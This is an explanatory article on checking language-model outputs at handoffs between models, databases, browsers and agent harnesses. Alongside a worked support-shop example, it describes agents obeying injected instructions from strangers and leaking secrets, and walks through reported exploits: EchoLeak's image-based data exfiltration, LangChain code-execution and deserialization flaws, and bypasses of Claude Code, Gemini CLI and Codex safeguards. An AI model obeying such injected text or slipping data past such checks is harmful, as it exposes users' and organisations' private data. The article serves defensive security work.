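# Validating unsafe AI outputs passed between models and services

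## How model outputs pass between systems, and what validation means

A large language model is a program that generates text, including computer code, from the text it receives. Many companies now sell products that connect several models to databases, web pages and outside services, and software in these products often acts on a model's output before anyone has read it. Output validation means checking a model's output before the next component uses it. It borrows much from older web security, where programmers learned to distrust whatever a visitor typed into a form. The new difficulty is that the dangerous text comes from inside the product, where developers tend to trust it.

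The orchestrator is the company or software that connects models, tools and services into one product. A handoff is where one component's output becomes another component's input. The sink is the component that receives the output and acts on it, and a validator is any check at a handoff.

### One email, five handoffs

Suppose a shop runs its customer support on three models. A customer emails to say that the phone in order 4471 arrived with a cracked screen and asks for a replacement. Model A summarises the email in two lines. Model B reads the summary and plans to find the order, check the delivery date, and offer a replacement if the return period is still open. To find the order, B sends an instruction to model C, which writes a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The database runs the query and returns the matching rows to B. B then writes a reply, which the service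 displays on a support page that both the customer and the shop's staff can open in a browser.

| Handoff | What passes | Sink | What the sink does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | A's two-line summary | Model B | Treats it as the customer's request and plans from it |
| Plan | B's instruction | Model C | Turns it into a query |
| Query | C's SQL | Database | Executes it with whatever rights the connection has |
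| Rows | The records found | Model B | Treats them as facts and writes a reply |
| Reply | B's text | Browser | Displays it, and runs any script that the page lets through |

Whether an output is unsafe depends on what receives it. Model B treats a script in the summary as text, but the same script in the reply can run in someone's browser. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the query and the reply as its two examples of how unchecked output can lead to cascading attacks: a database server executes generated SQL, or a web interface renders generated JavaScript.

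These flaws are old, but model output gives attackers a new way to reach them. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) examines eight classic web vulnerabilities and concludes that the weakness usually comes from a component that trusts generated content too much, not from the model, which acts as a "mediation layer" that carries an attacker's influence to that component. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view by matching unsafe handling of model output to two existing entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of software flaws: CWE-116 (improper encoding or escaping of output) and CWE-502 (rebuilding program objects from untrusted data).

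The query and the reply are easier to validate, because databases and browsers follow published grammars and engineers have decades of practice in guarding them. The summary, the plan and the rows all go to a model, which follows no such grammar.

### How a sentence in the email reaches the query or the browser

A model receives its instructions and the data it works on as one stream of text. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a vendor's guide to a list of risks from the security nonprofit OWASP, contrasts this with a database. A developer can use a parameterised query to send a database a fixed command and, separately, the values to fill in, so the database never runs a value as a command. Nothing enforces that separation inside a model's input. As a result, a model can follow text supplied as data as if it were an instruction, which is called prompt injection.

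It follows that an output deserves no more trust than the least trustworthy text that influenced it. If a model read the texts x₁ to xₙ, then

trust(output) ≤ min(trust(x₁), …, trust(xₙ)).

Before checking model A's summary of a customer's email, the orchestrator may not trust it more than the email itself. Most summaries of hostile emails will be harmless, but nobody can tell in advance which words of the input will shape which words of the output, so even careful instructions from the shop to model A don't make the summary more trustworthy than the email. A validator can make A's output more trustworthy by restricting what it may contain. If A may return only one of six complaint categories, and software rejects anything else, a hostile customer can still cause A to return the wrong category but can no longer pass a sentence to the next system.

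The problem with the query starts in the email, which asks, below the complaint about the phone, for the reply to include other customers' recent orders. Model A, told to summarise faithfully, keeps this as a second request. Model B receives the request in a summary written by the shop's own model, with no mark to show that the words came from outside, and plans a second lookup. Model C then writes a query that isn't restricted to one customer. The query is valid SQL, and the database runs it. The email contains no SQL, so a filter that searched incoming mail for database commands would find nothing. Model A does not malfunction either, since a faithful summary is enough to pass the request on.

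An attack through the browser only requires the text to be copied. The email contains web markup with a script, A quotes the passage, B repeats it in the reply, and the support page inserts the reply as live markup instead of plain text. The script affects only the sender's browser if no one else opens the page, but if an employee opens it, the script runs with the employee's login. This attack is called cross-site scripting, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian note that the stored form arises when an application saves generated text in a ticket, a report or a chat history and later displays it to another user.

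The rows can carry hostile text as well, even though they come from the shop's own database, because customers wrote some of what is in it. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, tested this on a job-listing site whose chatbot answered visitors from a database. The site used Langchain, a software library that links models to other programs, and the steps are close to those of the support service:

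1. Langchain sends the model one prompt that contains instructions, the layout of the tables and the visitor's question, and the model writes a query.
2. Langchain stops the model before it can invent a result, runs the query on the database and appends the real rows to the same prompt.
3. The model reads the whole text again and completes the answer.

By the last step, the developer's instructions, the visitor's question and the stored records are in a single text. The researchers ran seven attacks on GPT-3.5, repeating each 30 times. With the default prompt, a request in plain English was enough to read or change tables. The attacks that bypassed written restrictions in the prompt did so in every run. In one indirect attack, the attacker planted text in a job record, and a different user later asked an ordinary question. The planted text changed the answer that user received in every run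 of the simpler chatbot and in 60% of runs of a version that could issue several queries.

The models in these tests date from 2023, and the database connection had full rights over every table, so no restrictions at the sink limited the attacks. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about present-day products. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested seven models on a different attack, in which the model makes a server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses, and found that susceptibility varied substantially between models. A better model makes an attack less likely to get from the record to the answer, but it does not remove that path. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to deployed systems, recommends "zero-trust" towards any data supplied to the application, and both inspecting inputs and reviewing outputs.

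### Accidents and attacks

An insecure output is generated content that is unsafe by mistake. Suppose the customer's email is harmless, but model C omits the condition that limits the query to one customer. The database returns every customer's orders, and B may put some of them in the reply. An adversarial output is generated content that an attacker made unsafe, usually through text that the model read. The unrestricted query caused by the hostile sentence in the email is an example.

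The two queries may be identical, so a validator that reads only the SQL cannot distinguish them. Protecting the database does not require that, because a rule that every query must name the current customer blocks both.

A validator needs separate tests for accidental errors and deliberate attacks, because a score on one cannot replace a score on the other. Accidental errors occur where the model is weak, and a test on a large sample of ordinary queries gives a fair idea of how many the validator will catch next month. An attacker looks for cases the validator misses and reuses them. A validator that stops nearly all of a model's accidental errors may therefore stop very few deliberate ones.

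### Improper output handling, and how it differs from wrong answers

This weakness is usually called improper output handling, a name that comes from OWASP, whose lists of common security risks many companies use as a baseline. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines it as insufficient validation, sanitisation (removing or neutralising the dangerous parts) and handling of a model's outputs before they pass downstream to other components and systems. Because the prompt can control what the model generates, the entry compares the weakness to giving users "indirect access to additional functionality". The customer in the example has no account on the shop's database, but the customer's words still affect its queries through A, B and C. OWASP's first remedy is to treat the model like any other user and validate what it sends to backend functions.

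OWASP separates improper output handling from overreliance, a broader concern about depending too much on the accuracy or suitability of what a model generates. If model B misreads the delivery date and tells the customer, in harmless plain text, that the return period has ended, the answer is wrong, but no component has mishandled an output. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence insecure output handling* makes the same distinction, using overreliance for people trusting an answer's accuracy and improper handling for what software does with the output on its way to the next system.

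In a chain, the distinction between unsafe use of an output and an output that is wrong is less clear than these definitions suggest. OWASP's later lists renamed overreliance "misinformation", and by Respan's account the 2026 edition, which ranks improper output handling last of its ten risks, still keeps the two apart. But if model B could order replacements itself, the misread date would cause a refusal or a shipment with no person in between. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), another vendor's reading of the new edition, quotes the edition's warning that in such cases "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". A check on form cannot catch the misread date, because the order is well formed and B is entitled to place it. Catching the error requires comparing the date with the delivery record.

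### What a validator can do

A validator has four possible responses to an output.

- It can pass the output unchanged, as with a query that reads one customer's order.
- It can repair it. Before the reply reaches the browser, software can encode the characters that open a piece of markup, so that the browser shows them as ordinary text. The right repair depends on the sink, and OWASP asks for different encoding for web pages and for database queries.
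- It can block the output, for instance a query that would delete a table.
- It can escalate, which means sending the output to a person or to a slower and more thorough check. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises human approval before a system sends external emails, runs scripts, updates a database or changes permissions.

Each response has drawbacks. A repair can change the query's meaning. For example, a tool that adds a limit of ten rows to every query will make B report ten orders to a customer who has fourteen. After a block, the chain still has to do something. If the orchestrator lets model C retry until a query gets through, an attacker gets as many attempts as the retry limit allows. Escalation takes time, and a reviewer who sees the query without the email may be unable to tell that anything is wrong with it.

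The validator can also break. It may time out, crash or return an answer that the surrounding software cannot read. A system fails open if it then lets the output through unchecked, and fails closed if it blocks the output. Failing open keeps the service running during a fault, but anyone who can cause the fault, perhaps with an unusually long email, can bypass the check. Failing closed prevents this bypass but lets the same person halt the service. An orchestrator can set this behavior separately for each handoff. For example, it might send replies when the tone check is down but block all queries when the query check is down.

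### Hits, misses and false alarms

Three ratios describe how well a validator sorts unsafe outputs from safe ones. The counts below are invented. Model C wrote 10,000 queries, 100 of which were unsafe.

| | Validator flags it | Validator passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe query | 90 (hits) | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Safe query | 198 (false alarms) | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

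Recall is the share of unsafe outputs that the validator catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of safe outputs that it wrongly flags, 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are unsafe. Despite the high recall and low false positive rate, precision is only 90 out of 288, or about 31%, which means the validator raises about two false alarms for every unsafe output it catches.

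Precision depends on how rare unsafe outputs are. If only 10 of the 10,000 queries were unsafe, the same recall and false positive rate would give 9 hits and about 200 false alarms, and precision would fall to roughly 4%. A person reviewing the flagged queries would see more than twenty safe ones for each unsafe one, and would probably begin to approve them without checking carefully. Overall accuracy does not reveal these problems, since a validator that passed every query in the table would be right 99% of the time and catch nothing unsafe.

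False alarms also add up along a chain. If each of the five handoffs has a validator with a 2% false positive rate, and the validators' errors are independent, about 10% of harmless emails will set off at least one of them (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096).

### Who controls which handoff

The shop could have built all of this itself, but more often one company supplies the models, another hosts the database, and the orchestrator writes the software that connects them. Each of them can then check only part of the path an output takes between systems.

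The model supplier can train model C to avoid destructive queries and can screen the inputs and outputs of its own service, but it does not normally know what rights the shop's database connection has or which customer is asking. The database host can enforce those rights. If the shop connects through a read-only account, the database will refuse any deletion. But the host receives the query without the email that prompted it, so it may be unable to tell an unrestricted search from a routine report. Only the orchestrator can see both the email and the database connection. It knows who wrote the email, chooses what each model may read, sets up the database account and decides whether a validator checks C's queries before they reach the database. It also largely controls how the reply is handled, because it writes the page that determines what the browser treats as text and what it runs, though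 the browser belongs to someone else.

The orchestrator has no access to what happens inside an outside tool. If the shop had bought the order lookup as a finished service, the query would be a handoff inside another company's product, and the shop could check only the request it sends and the rows it gets back. OWASP lists inadequate input validation by third-party extensions as one of the conditions that make improper output handling worse. In one of its scenarios, a general-purpose model passes its response unchecked to an extension that also offers administrative functions meant for another, more privileged model, and the extension shuts down for maintenance. The model's operator and the extension's provider could each plausibly have expected the other to check the response, and legal duties do not always settle which of them should have.

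More suppliers also mean more places for a weakness. If component i is vulnerable with probability P(Vᵢ), and the components are independent, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* puts the probability that the system is vulnerable at

P(V) ≈ 1 − ∏(1 − P(Vᵢ)).

If five components each have a 5% chance of a weakness, the formula gives about a 23% chance that at least one has one. The formula assumes independence, which is doubtful for the support service because one email influences every step and A, B and C may be copies of the same model. When weaknesses tend to occur together, the chance that at least one component has one is lower than the formula gives, but the chance that several fail on the same email is higher. This increases the risk for an orchestrator that relies on model C to refuse what model B let through.

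## Reported failures at the points where systems connect

The shop's support service is invented, but real products have failed at the same kinds of handoff. Typically, a security researcher builds a working attack, reports it privately to the vendor, and publishes an account after the vendor releases a fix. These accounts are useful evidence because they follow one output through every component that handled it.

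### Generated code in an early version of LangChain

LangChain, the library behind the job-listing chatbot that Pedro and colleagues attacked, once included a component for answering arithmetic questions. A model wrote a short Python program to answer the user's question, and LangChain ran the program without validating it and returned the result. A user could therefore word a question so that the model wrote code for some other purpose, which then ran with the application's permissions. The flaw is listed as CVE-2023-29374 in the CVE catalogue of publicly known software vulnerabilities. LangChain's developers replaced the Python interpreter with a library that evaluates only numerical expressions.

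The case is now mostly of historical interest, because the products in later reports did have validators, often several.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. It first retrieves material that seems relevant and adds it to the model's input with the question. The model writes its answer in Markdown, a simple notation for links, images and formatting, and the chat page converts the answer into web content. Only employees can use Copilot, but text from outsiders can reach the model because anyone can email an employee.

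Researchers at Aim Labs, then Aim Security's research department, used this route to get private data out of an organisation and named the flaw EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how the attack passed four checks.

1. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI system, and the classifier let it through.
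2. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers. The filter recognised the usual way of writing a link or an image in Markdown but missed another valid way.
3. The chat page gave the browser a list of sites from which it could load images, a standard web protection. The attacker's site was not on the list. Microsoft Teams was, and a Teams service would fetch an outside address on request.
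4. Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer. The email's instructions told it to leave this one out.

The data leaked when Copilot's answer reached the browser. The answer contained an image whose address included private information, and the browser sent that information out by requesting the image. Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open or click anything, but they did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. If an output deserves no more trust than its least trusted source, Copilot's answer deserved only as much trust as a stranger's email, yet the page allowed the browser to fetch an address from it.

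An attacker could have obtained anything in the model's input, including the chat history and any files Copilot had retrieved. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw affected no customers. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual scale for software flaws, and also reports no evidence of malicious use.

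According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised the patch in May. Customers did not have to do anything because Microsoft runs the service. Ravia believes no setting available to them would have prevented the attack. His explanation of how each check failed can help developers of similarly designed orchestrators, but he does not explain what Microsoft changed, so they cannot copy the fix.

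Ravia argues that it was almost impossible for the first check to catch the email, because its instructions could pass for a colleague's ordinary request. He proposes a new category, "LLM scope violation", for cases in which untrusted text directs a model to private data outside that text. His company sells a product against such violations, so it has a reason to want a separate category. Willison (2025) sees EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already found in a dozen products, all of which combined private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. On either view, the way to send data out was the easiest of the three to remove. An assistant that cannot read email or company files is of little use, but preventing the page from loading images from addresses written by the model would have stopped this attack whatever the email contained.

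### LangChain's saved messages

Two years after the arithmetic flaw, LangChain had a less obvious one. Programs often convert objects in memory into text to store or send them (serialization), and later rebuild the objects from that text (deserialization). LangChain does both when it streams events, writes logs, keeps a conversation's history or saves responses for reuse. A model's response therefore passes into a message object, then into stored text, and later back into the running application.

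LangChain marks its own objects in the stored text with a reserved key. The function that rebuilds them used an allow-list to limit the kinds of object it could create, but the functions that write the text failed to escape ordinary data containing the reserved key. If a hostile instruction caused a model to put the right structure into a response's metadata, LangChain stored it as data and read it back as one of its own objects.

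Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher found the flaw, describes it as missing code rather than bad code, which helps explain why it remained in a heavily used library for two and a half years. The researcher first examined the function that reads the stored text, because the danger appears there, and only later saw that the error was in the functions that write it.

With default settings, the rebuilding function could fill in secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from the application's environment. Cyata also found a permitted kind of object that makes a network request as soon as it is created, so an attacker who never saw the chatbot's replies could still receive a secret. The company did not find a way to run arbitrary code through loading alone, because a later part of the program also had to process a template inside the object. The flaw, CVE-2025-68664, has a severity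 score of 9.3, the same as EchoLeak.

LangChain's advisory *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (GitHub, 2025) lists twelve ways an application could be vulnerable. The most common involves response fields that an attacker can influence through prompt injection. The list includes one version of LangChain's event streaming but not the next, so two applications with nearly the same features could differ in their exposure.

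Cyata reported the flaw on 4 December 2025, LangChain's maintainers acknowledged it the next day, and the advisory and corrected versions appeared before Christmas. The maintainers added the missing step to the writing functions. They also changed the reading function's defaults to shorten the allow-list, stop automatic access to secrets, and block templates of the kind that can run code. The first change protects only data that LangChain writes after the update, so the stricter defaults matter for applications that load text written by someone else. The maintainers warned that these defaults would break some existing applications. Cyata also reports a closely related flaw in the JavaScript version of LangChain.

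Any reviewer of the 2023 arithmetic component would have recognised its Python interpreter as a dangerous sink, but few developers would look for one in the code that saves a chat history.

### Approving a command and publishing its output

Coding agents are models connected to software that lets them read and change files and run commands. Many projects attach one to GitHub, where they keep their code, so that it responds automatically when someone reports a bug or proposes a change. On a public project, strangers can do both. The agent runs on a temporary machine that may hold credentials for the model and for the project's code.

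In 2026 Elad Meged of Novee Security, a company that builds agents for security testing, attacked three of these products: Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. He tested each in its vendor's own project with the default configuration. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) points out that the vendors therefore could not attribute the failures to a customer's mistake. Meged says the vulnerabilities are in the harness, the software that turns the model's output into commands, decides which to approve and handles the results. He sees prompt injection only as the way the attack was delivered.

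Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes the basic sequence. A stranger submits a tidy-looking bug report that contains a few commands. The agent extracts the commands, the harness approves them because they look safe, and the agent posts the results in the public discussion. "Neither decision is wrong alone," Meged says, but together they let a stranger read secrets from the machine.

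The approval check tests whether a command could damage something, so a command that only reads a file passes. The publishing step then checks whether the agent may post a comment, which is part of its job. Neither tests whether the contents of this file may appear in that comment. The shop could make the same mistake if it let model B read staff notes about a customer and also write to the customer. The checks on the lookup and the email could both work as designed, and the email could still contain the notes.

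Testing each read or write decision separately will miss leaks that depend on the combination of source and destination. If an agent may read from 20 sources and write to 5 destinations, testing them separately covers 25 decisions, but there are 100 possible pairs, and any of them could be a leak.

Aonan Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University found the same combination, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. They got Anthropic's security-review agent to post credentials as "findings" in a comment, and Google's agent to publish its own access key. GitHub's Copilot Agent had three further protections. It removed secrets from the environment in which commands ran, scanned outputs for secrets and restricted network connections. The first failed because a command could read the secrets from the process that had started it. The scanner did not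 recognise the secrets in encoded form, and the network rules allowed the agent to send them out in an ordinary update to the project's code.

### Three rounds with Claude Code

Witts reports that Anthropic's harness ran 23 checks for hostile commands. The first attack used an option of git, the program that tracks changes to code. The validator treated the option's value as harmless text, but git interpreted it as the location of a program to run, so the attacker could run any code. In EchoLeak, Copilot's link filter and the chat page had also interpreted the same characters differently.

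Anthropic responded by removing the agent's access to the command shell. Meged then extracted secrets using read commands that the harness approved automatically. After another patch, he used Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), this worked because Claude Code's web tool had approved the site's whole domain, including pages that an attacker controlled. The agent's requests changed public download counters, and the attacker could recover the secrets from the counts without the agent ever contacting the attacker's own server. In EchoLeak, the list of allowed sites had similarly approved a Teams domain without regard to what a particular address on it could do.

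Anthropic fixed the last flaw in version 2.1.163 and paid a bounty in each round. Meged told Help Net Security that the fixes "weren't inadequate or lazy" and that each one closed the specific hole. But each fix also changed what counted as safe, which showed him where to look next. He argues that paying for one bypass at a time lets a vendor treat a problem as closed while the underlying exposure remains.

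### Google's ignored allow-list and OpenAI's shared folder

Google's advisory *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (GitHub, 2026) covers two flaws and is rated 10.0, the highest possible severity. Operators could give Gemini CLI a list of permitted commands, and Google recommended a strict list for projects that let the agent sort bug reports from strangers. However, in the mode that approves actions without asking a person, Gemini CLI ignored the details of the list even when the operator had configured it correctly, so an agent permitted to run one harmless command could run any command.

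The second flaw was that Gemini CLI, when no person was present, trusted the folder it was working in and loaded settings from it, even if the folder held a stranger's proposed change to the code. Hostile settings could then cause code to run on the machine. SecurityWeek's *Critical Gemini CLI Flaw Enabled Host Code Execution, Supply Chain Attacks* quotes Novee's researchers as saying that the program loaded any agent configuration it found in the folder without review.

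Witts adds that Gemini CLI removed secrets from the environment of the commands it started, but those commands could still read the secrets from the parent process, which the advisory does not mention. Guan's team found the same gap in GitHub's agent.

Since version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI applies the allow-list in the automatic mode and doesn't trust a folder until the operator marks it as trusted. Google warned that some existing workflows would fail, possibly without an error message. Projects that handle untrusted text must follow Google's hardening guidance before marking the folder as trusted. The orchestrator therefore now sets whether a folder is trusted, and that setting can still be wrong.

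OpenAI's Codex had a related weakness in a workflow that looked for duplicate bug reports. The workflow ran the agent twice in the same folder, with more privileges the second time. During the first run, a malicious bug report could make the agent write to AGENTS.md, the file that holds Codex's standing instructions. The second run then loaded that file as trusted. Codex ran in a sandbox, a restricted environment that protected certain files from change, but this did not stop AGENTS.md from carrying instructions between runs.

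Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that OpenAI divided the workflow into isolated jobs and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. The researchers warned that other organisations with similar workflows could still be vulnerable. Witts writes that the vendors have patched all the vulnerabilities. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI's change to its own project does not alter similar workflows at other companies.

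The vendors' responses differed in scope. Google presented its response as an update to its trust model, and Meged preferred it because it identified a structural problem. GitHub first called Guan's finding a "previously identified architectural limitation", then reopened the report and paid $500, according to Techzine. It has since announced plans for narrower access to secrets and a firewall on outgoing connections. A redesign can remove a whole class of attack, but it also breaks workflows that customers depend on, which may explain why vendors often start with a narrower patch.

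### What the failures have in common

The LangChain flaw of 2023 involved no check. The two flaws in Google's advisory arose because Gemini CLI ignored the details of a configured allow-list and trusted a folder automatically. In most of the other failures, a check verified one fact, but a later component relied on a different one.

| Case | What the check established | What the next component relied on |
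|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, incoming email | The text did not look like an attack on an AI system | The text could safely share the model's input with private files |
| EchoLeak, image list | The address belonged to an approved service | Nothing sent there would leave Microsoft's systems |
| LangChain, 2025 | The object was of a permitted kind | LangChain had created it |
| Claude Code, reading commands | The command changed nothing | Its output was fit to leave the machine |
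| Codex | The agent wrote only where the sandbox allowed | The instructions in the folder came from the project's staff |

Meged proposes checking trust again when a component uses an output, instead of relying on an earlier judgment. This would help with Codex, where the second run could have treated the file as untrusted. The LangChain flaw of 2025 shows that earlier components must also keep the information a later check needs. LangChain checked objects against its allow-list at the point of use, but by then the stored text no longer showed whether a structure came from LangChain or from a model's response.

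The cases also suggest that adding checks of the same kind brings diminishing returns. Anthropic had 23 checks for hostile commands, but the attack exploited a difference in interpretation that none of them covered. The four protections in the EchoLeak case were more varied, and Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes an attack that had to chain several bypasses. This made the attack harder to build, but a determined team still managed it.

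### What case reports cannot show

None of these accounts reveals how often handoffs fail. If N handoffs are in use, a share p of them have an exploitable flaw, and someone finds and publishes each flaw with probability d, then

expected reports ≈ N × p × d.

The number of reports does not show how many flawed handoffs exist. Ten reports could mean there are 1,000, of which researchers found 1%, or 20, of which they found half. Cyata cites about 98 million downloads of LangChain in one month, but one application may download the library many times, and the figure does not show how many applications used any of the twelve vulnerable features. The number of reports is also uncertain. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists a single CVE number for Google's advisory, which describes two flaws and credits researchers from two companies, so it could be counted as one report or two.

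The chance that a flaw will be discovered also varies widely between products. Cyata's researcher chose LangChain's core because earlier work had concentrated on its tools and integrations, and the flaw had been there all along. Researchers favour products that are famous, open to inspection or covered by a bounty programme. LangChain paid $4,000 for this flaw, when its previous awards had not exceeded $125. A chain built by a bank or hospital for its own staff may be much weaker and never appear in a public report. Aim Security, Cyata and Novee sell security products or services, so they benefit from findings that look new and alarming.

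Severity scores measure how bad an attack could be, not how likely it is. They also aren't always comparable. For example, Google's 10.0 and the 6.0 for the last Claude Code flaw come from different versions of the CVSS scale.

Reports also contain little about the attacks that validators stopped. Ravia's is a partial exception, because he describes his failed attempts. Copilot's filter removed ordinary links, the browser blocked images from the attacker's own site, and the first workaround for that block worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site. A less persistent attacker might have given up at any of these points, and nobody would have published an account of the attempt.

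## Incident records, expert rankings and scans of deployed software

Estimates of how often handoffs fail come from incident reports, polls of practitioners and scans of large amounts of software. In the best-known recent attempt, OWASP combined a poll with a collection of incidents and moved improper output handling to the bottom of its list.

### How OWASP built its 2026 ranking

On 3 August, OWASP (2026) published its current list of ten risks for applications built on language models. Earlier editions relied only on practitioners' judgment. For this one, the project also gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It built classifiers to read the records and found that 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail to be assigned a category. ReversingLabs attributes these counts to Steve Wilson, who founded the list. OWASP's own announcement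 refers only to "thousands" of incidents.

The vote carried three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter:

final score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents.

According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders feared that one noisy year of incident data could override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. They wanted the data to move an entry by a tier when the two differed widely, but not to rewrite the list.

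Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Sensitive information disclosure, in second place, did well on both measures. If OWASP had averaged positions, prompt injection would have scored at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, while an entry in second place on both measures would have scored 2 and ranked higher. OWASP therefore probably averaged scores instead of positions, which would let a wide lead in the vote make up for a low incident count.

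### The fall of improper output handling

Improper output handling ranked second in OWASP's 2023 list, fifth in the 2025 edition and tenth in 2026. OWASP's *LLM02*, the early entry, defines the risk in the same words as the 2025 one, so the first drop did not come from a narrower definition. OWASP widened the definition before the second drop. Invicti lists two additions. One covers terminals and code editors, which can interpret certain characters in a model's output as display commands. The other covers programs that automatically fetch any outside address in an output, which is how the data left Copilot in the EchoLeak attack. Respan lists a third addition, insecure code that programming assistants generate at scale.

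The entry fell even though a wider category should collect more incidents. Advait Patel, an engineer who created one of OWASP's security tools, told ReversingLabs that it dropped "because everything above it got more urgent, not because output handling got safe". The entries' positions only partly support his explanation.

| Risk | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |
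| Excessive agency (a model with more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs) | 6 | 3 |
| System prompt leakage, now hidden context exposure (instructions and settings that users should not see) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the similarity search that selects documents for a model) | 8 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use of computing, which can run up large bills) | 10 | 6 |

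The rise of excessive agency, misinformation and unbounded consumption would alone have put improper output handling in eighth place. It finished tenth because two entries that fell in the ranking also overtook it. OWASP had broadened one of them, hidden context exposure, but according to Invicti it did not change the scope of the other, vector and embedding weaknesses, so improper output handling fell even relative to a risk that did not rise. Because the vote counted heavily, practitioners probably also ranked improper output handling low, regardless of the incident data.

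The renumbering can confuse anyone who compares records over time, because LLM05 meant improper output handling in 2025 and means data and model poisoning in 2026. A security finding labeled LLM05 without the year is therefore ambiguous.

### Better defended, filed elsewhere or never recorded

Developers may simply have become better at handling outputs. OWASP uses an argument of this kind to explain the low incident count for prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes its remark that because teams fight injection hard, "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". In rough terms,

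recorded incidents ≈ attempts × share that succeed × share that someone records.

If a fifth of all successful attacks were recorded, 10,000 attempts with a 1% success rate would leave 20 records, and so would 200 attempts with a 50% success rate. We therefore can't tell from the count alone whether a system is well defended and heavily attacked or weak and rarely attacked. This makes OWASP's argument hard to test, because OWASP could cite a high count as evidence that prompt injection is dangerous and a low count as evidence that teams are working hard against it. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which fits poorly with the idea that few incidents mean strong defences.

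The argument is weaker still for improper output handling. Practitioners who were spending heavily to control a risk would presumably vote for it, as they did for prompt injection. A low vote could mean they consider the problem solved or have stopped thinking about it. Developers have long had good defences, such as encoding text for a browser, but the failures in Copilot, LangChain and the coding agents all date from 2025 or 2026 and affected companies with capable security teams.

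Incidents may also be recorded under other categories. OWASP defines excessive agency as a weakness that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs, whatever caused the model to misbehave. Suppose a hostile email leads the shop's model C to write a query that deletes a table, and the database runs it. The email is a prompt injection. The database account had deletion rights it didn't need, which is excessive agency, and nobody validated the query, which is improper output handling. A classifier that assigns one category per incident has to leave out two correct ones, and a reader who sees a deleted table will probably think of permissions first.

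Official cataloguing advice has a similar effect. In *CWE-1426*, the Common Weakness Enumeration entry for improper validation of generative AI output, MITRE tells analysts to investigate whether the root cause is really an older, well-known weakness. For an injected operating-system command, it suggests the existing entry for command injection. This is sound advice for someone fixing the flaw, but it means the record may never mention that a model wrote the command. Since December 2025, OWASP has also had a separate top ten for agents that use tools and keep memory between sessions, and many incidents fall on the boundary between its two lists.

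Other failures may never enter a database. Vulnerability databases mainly cover software that other people install or use, so they rarely record flaws in a company's internal chains. Insecure generated code is even harder to count. If an assistant writes a vulnerable query, a developer accepts it and a tester finds it a year later, the tester will report an ordinary SQL injection. OWASP added such code to the entry, which therefore covers failures that incident records capture poorly.

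The misfiling and the gaps are better supported than the idea that output handling has become safe, because both follow from published definitions and from how the databases work. Their size is unknown, but OWASP or another group could estimate it by sampling incidents and recording every check that failed in each, instead of assigning it a single category.

### What a collection of incidents contains

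Collections often use the word "incident" for more than events that harmed someone. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an open dataset of 7,725 entries, is close in size to OWASP's corpus, although nothing shows that the two share entries. Under its public rules, the dataset includes real attacks, published vulnerabilities, attacks that researchers have demonstrated, and security testers' findings. It also includes one entry for each test in garak, a program that probes models for weaknesses. Each of these entries describes a type of attack that a tester can try, and it may correspond to any number of victims, including none.

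Several of the dataset's other rules affect what a count would mean:

- Its software finds vulnerabilities by searching public databases for 56 keywords related to AI. A flaw in the handling of a model's output will be missing if its description uses none of them.
- When two entries describe the same case, the software merges them and keeps the higher severity rating, which makes the collection look more severe than its sources.
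- One entry can carry several OWASP categories, so the category totals can add up to more than the number of incidents.
- Each entry has a quality grade, "curated", "reviewed" or "auto", and a count that ignores the grades gives all three the same weight.

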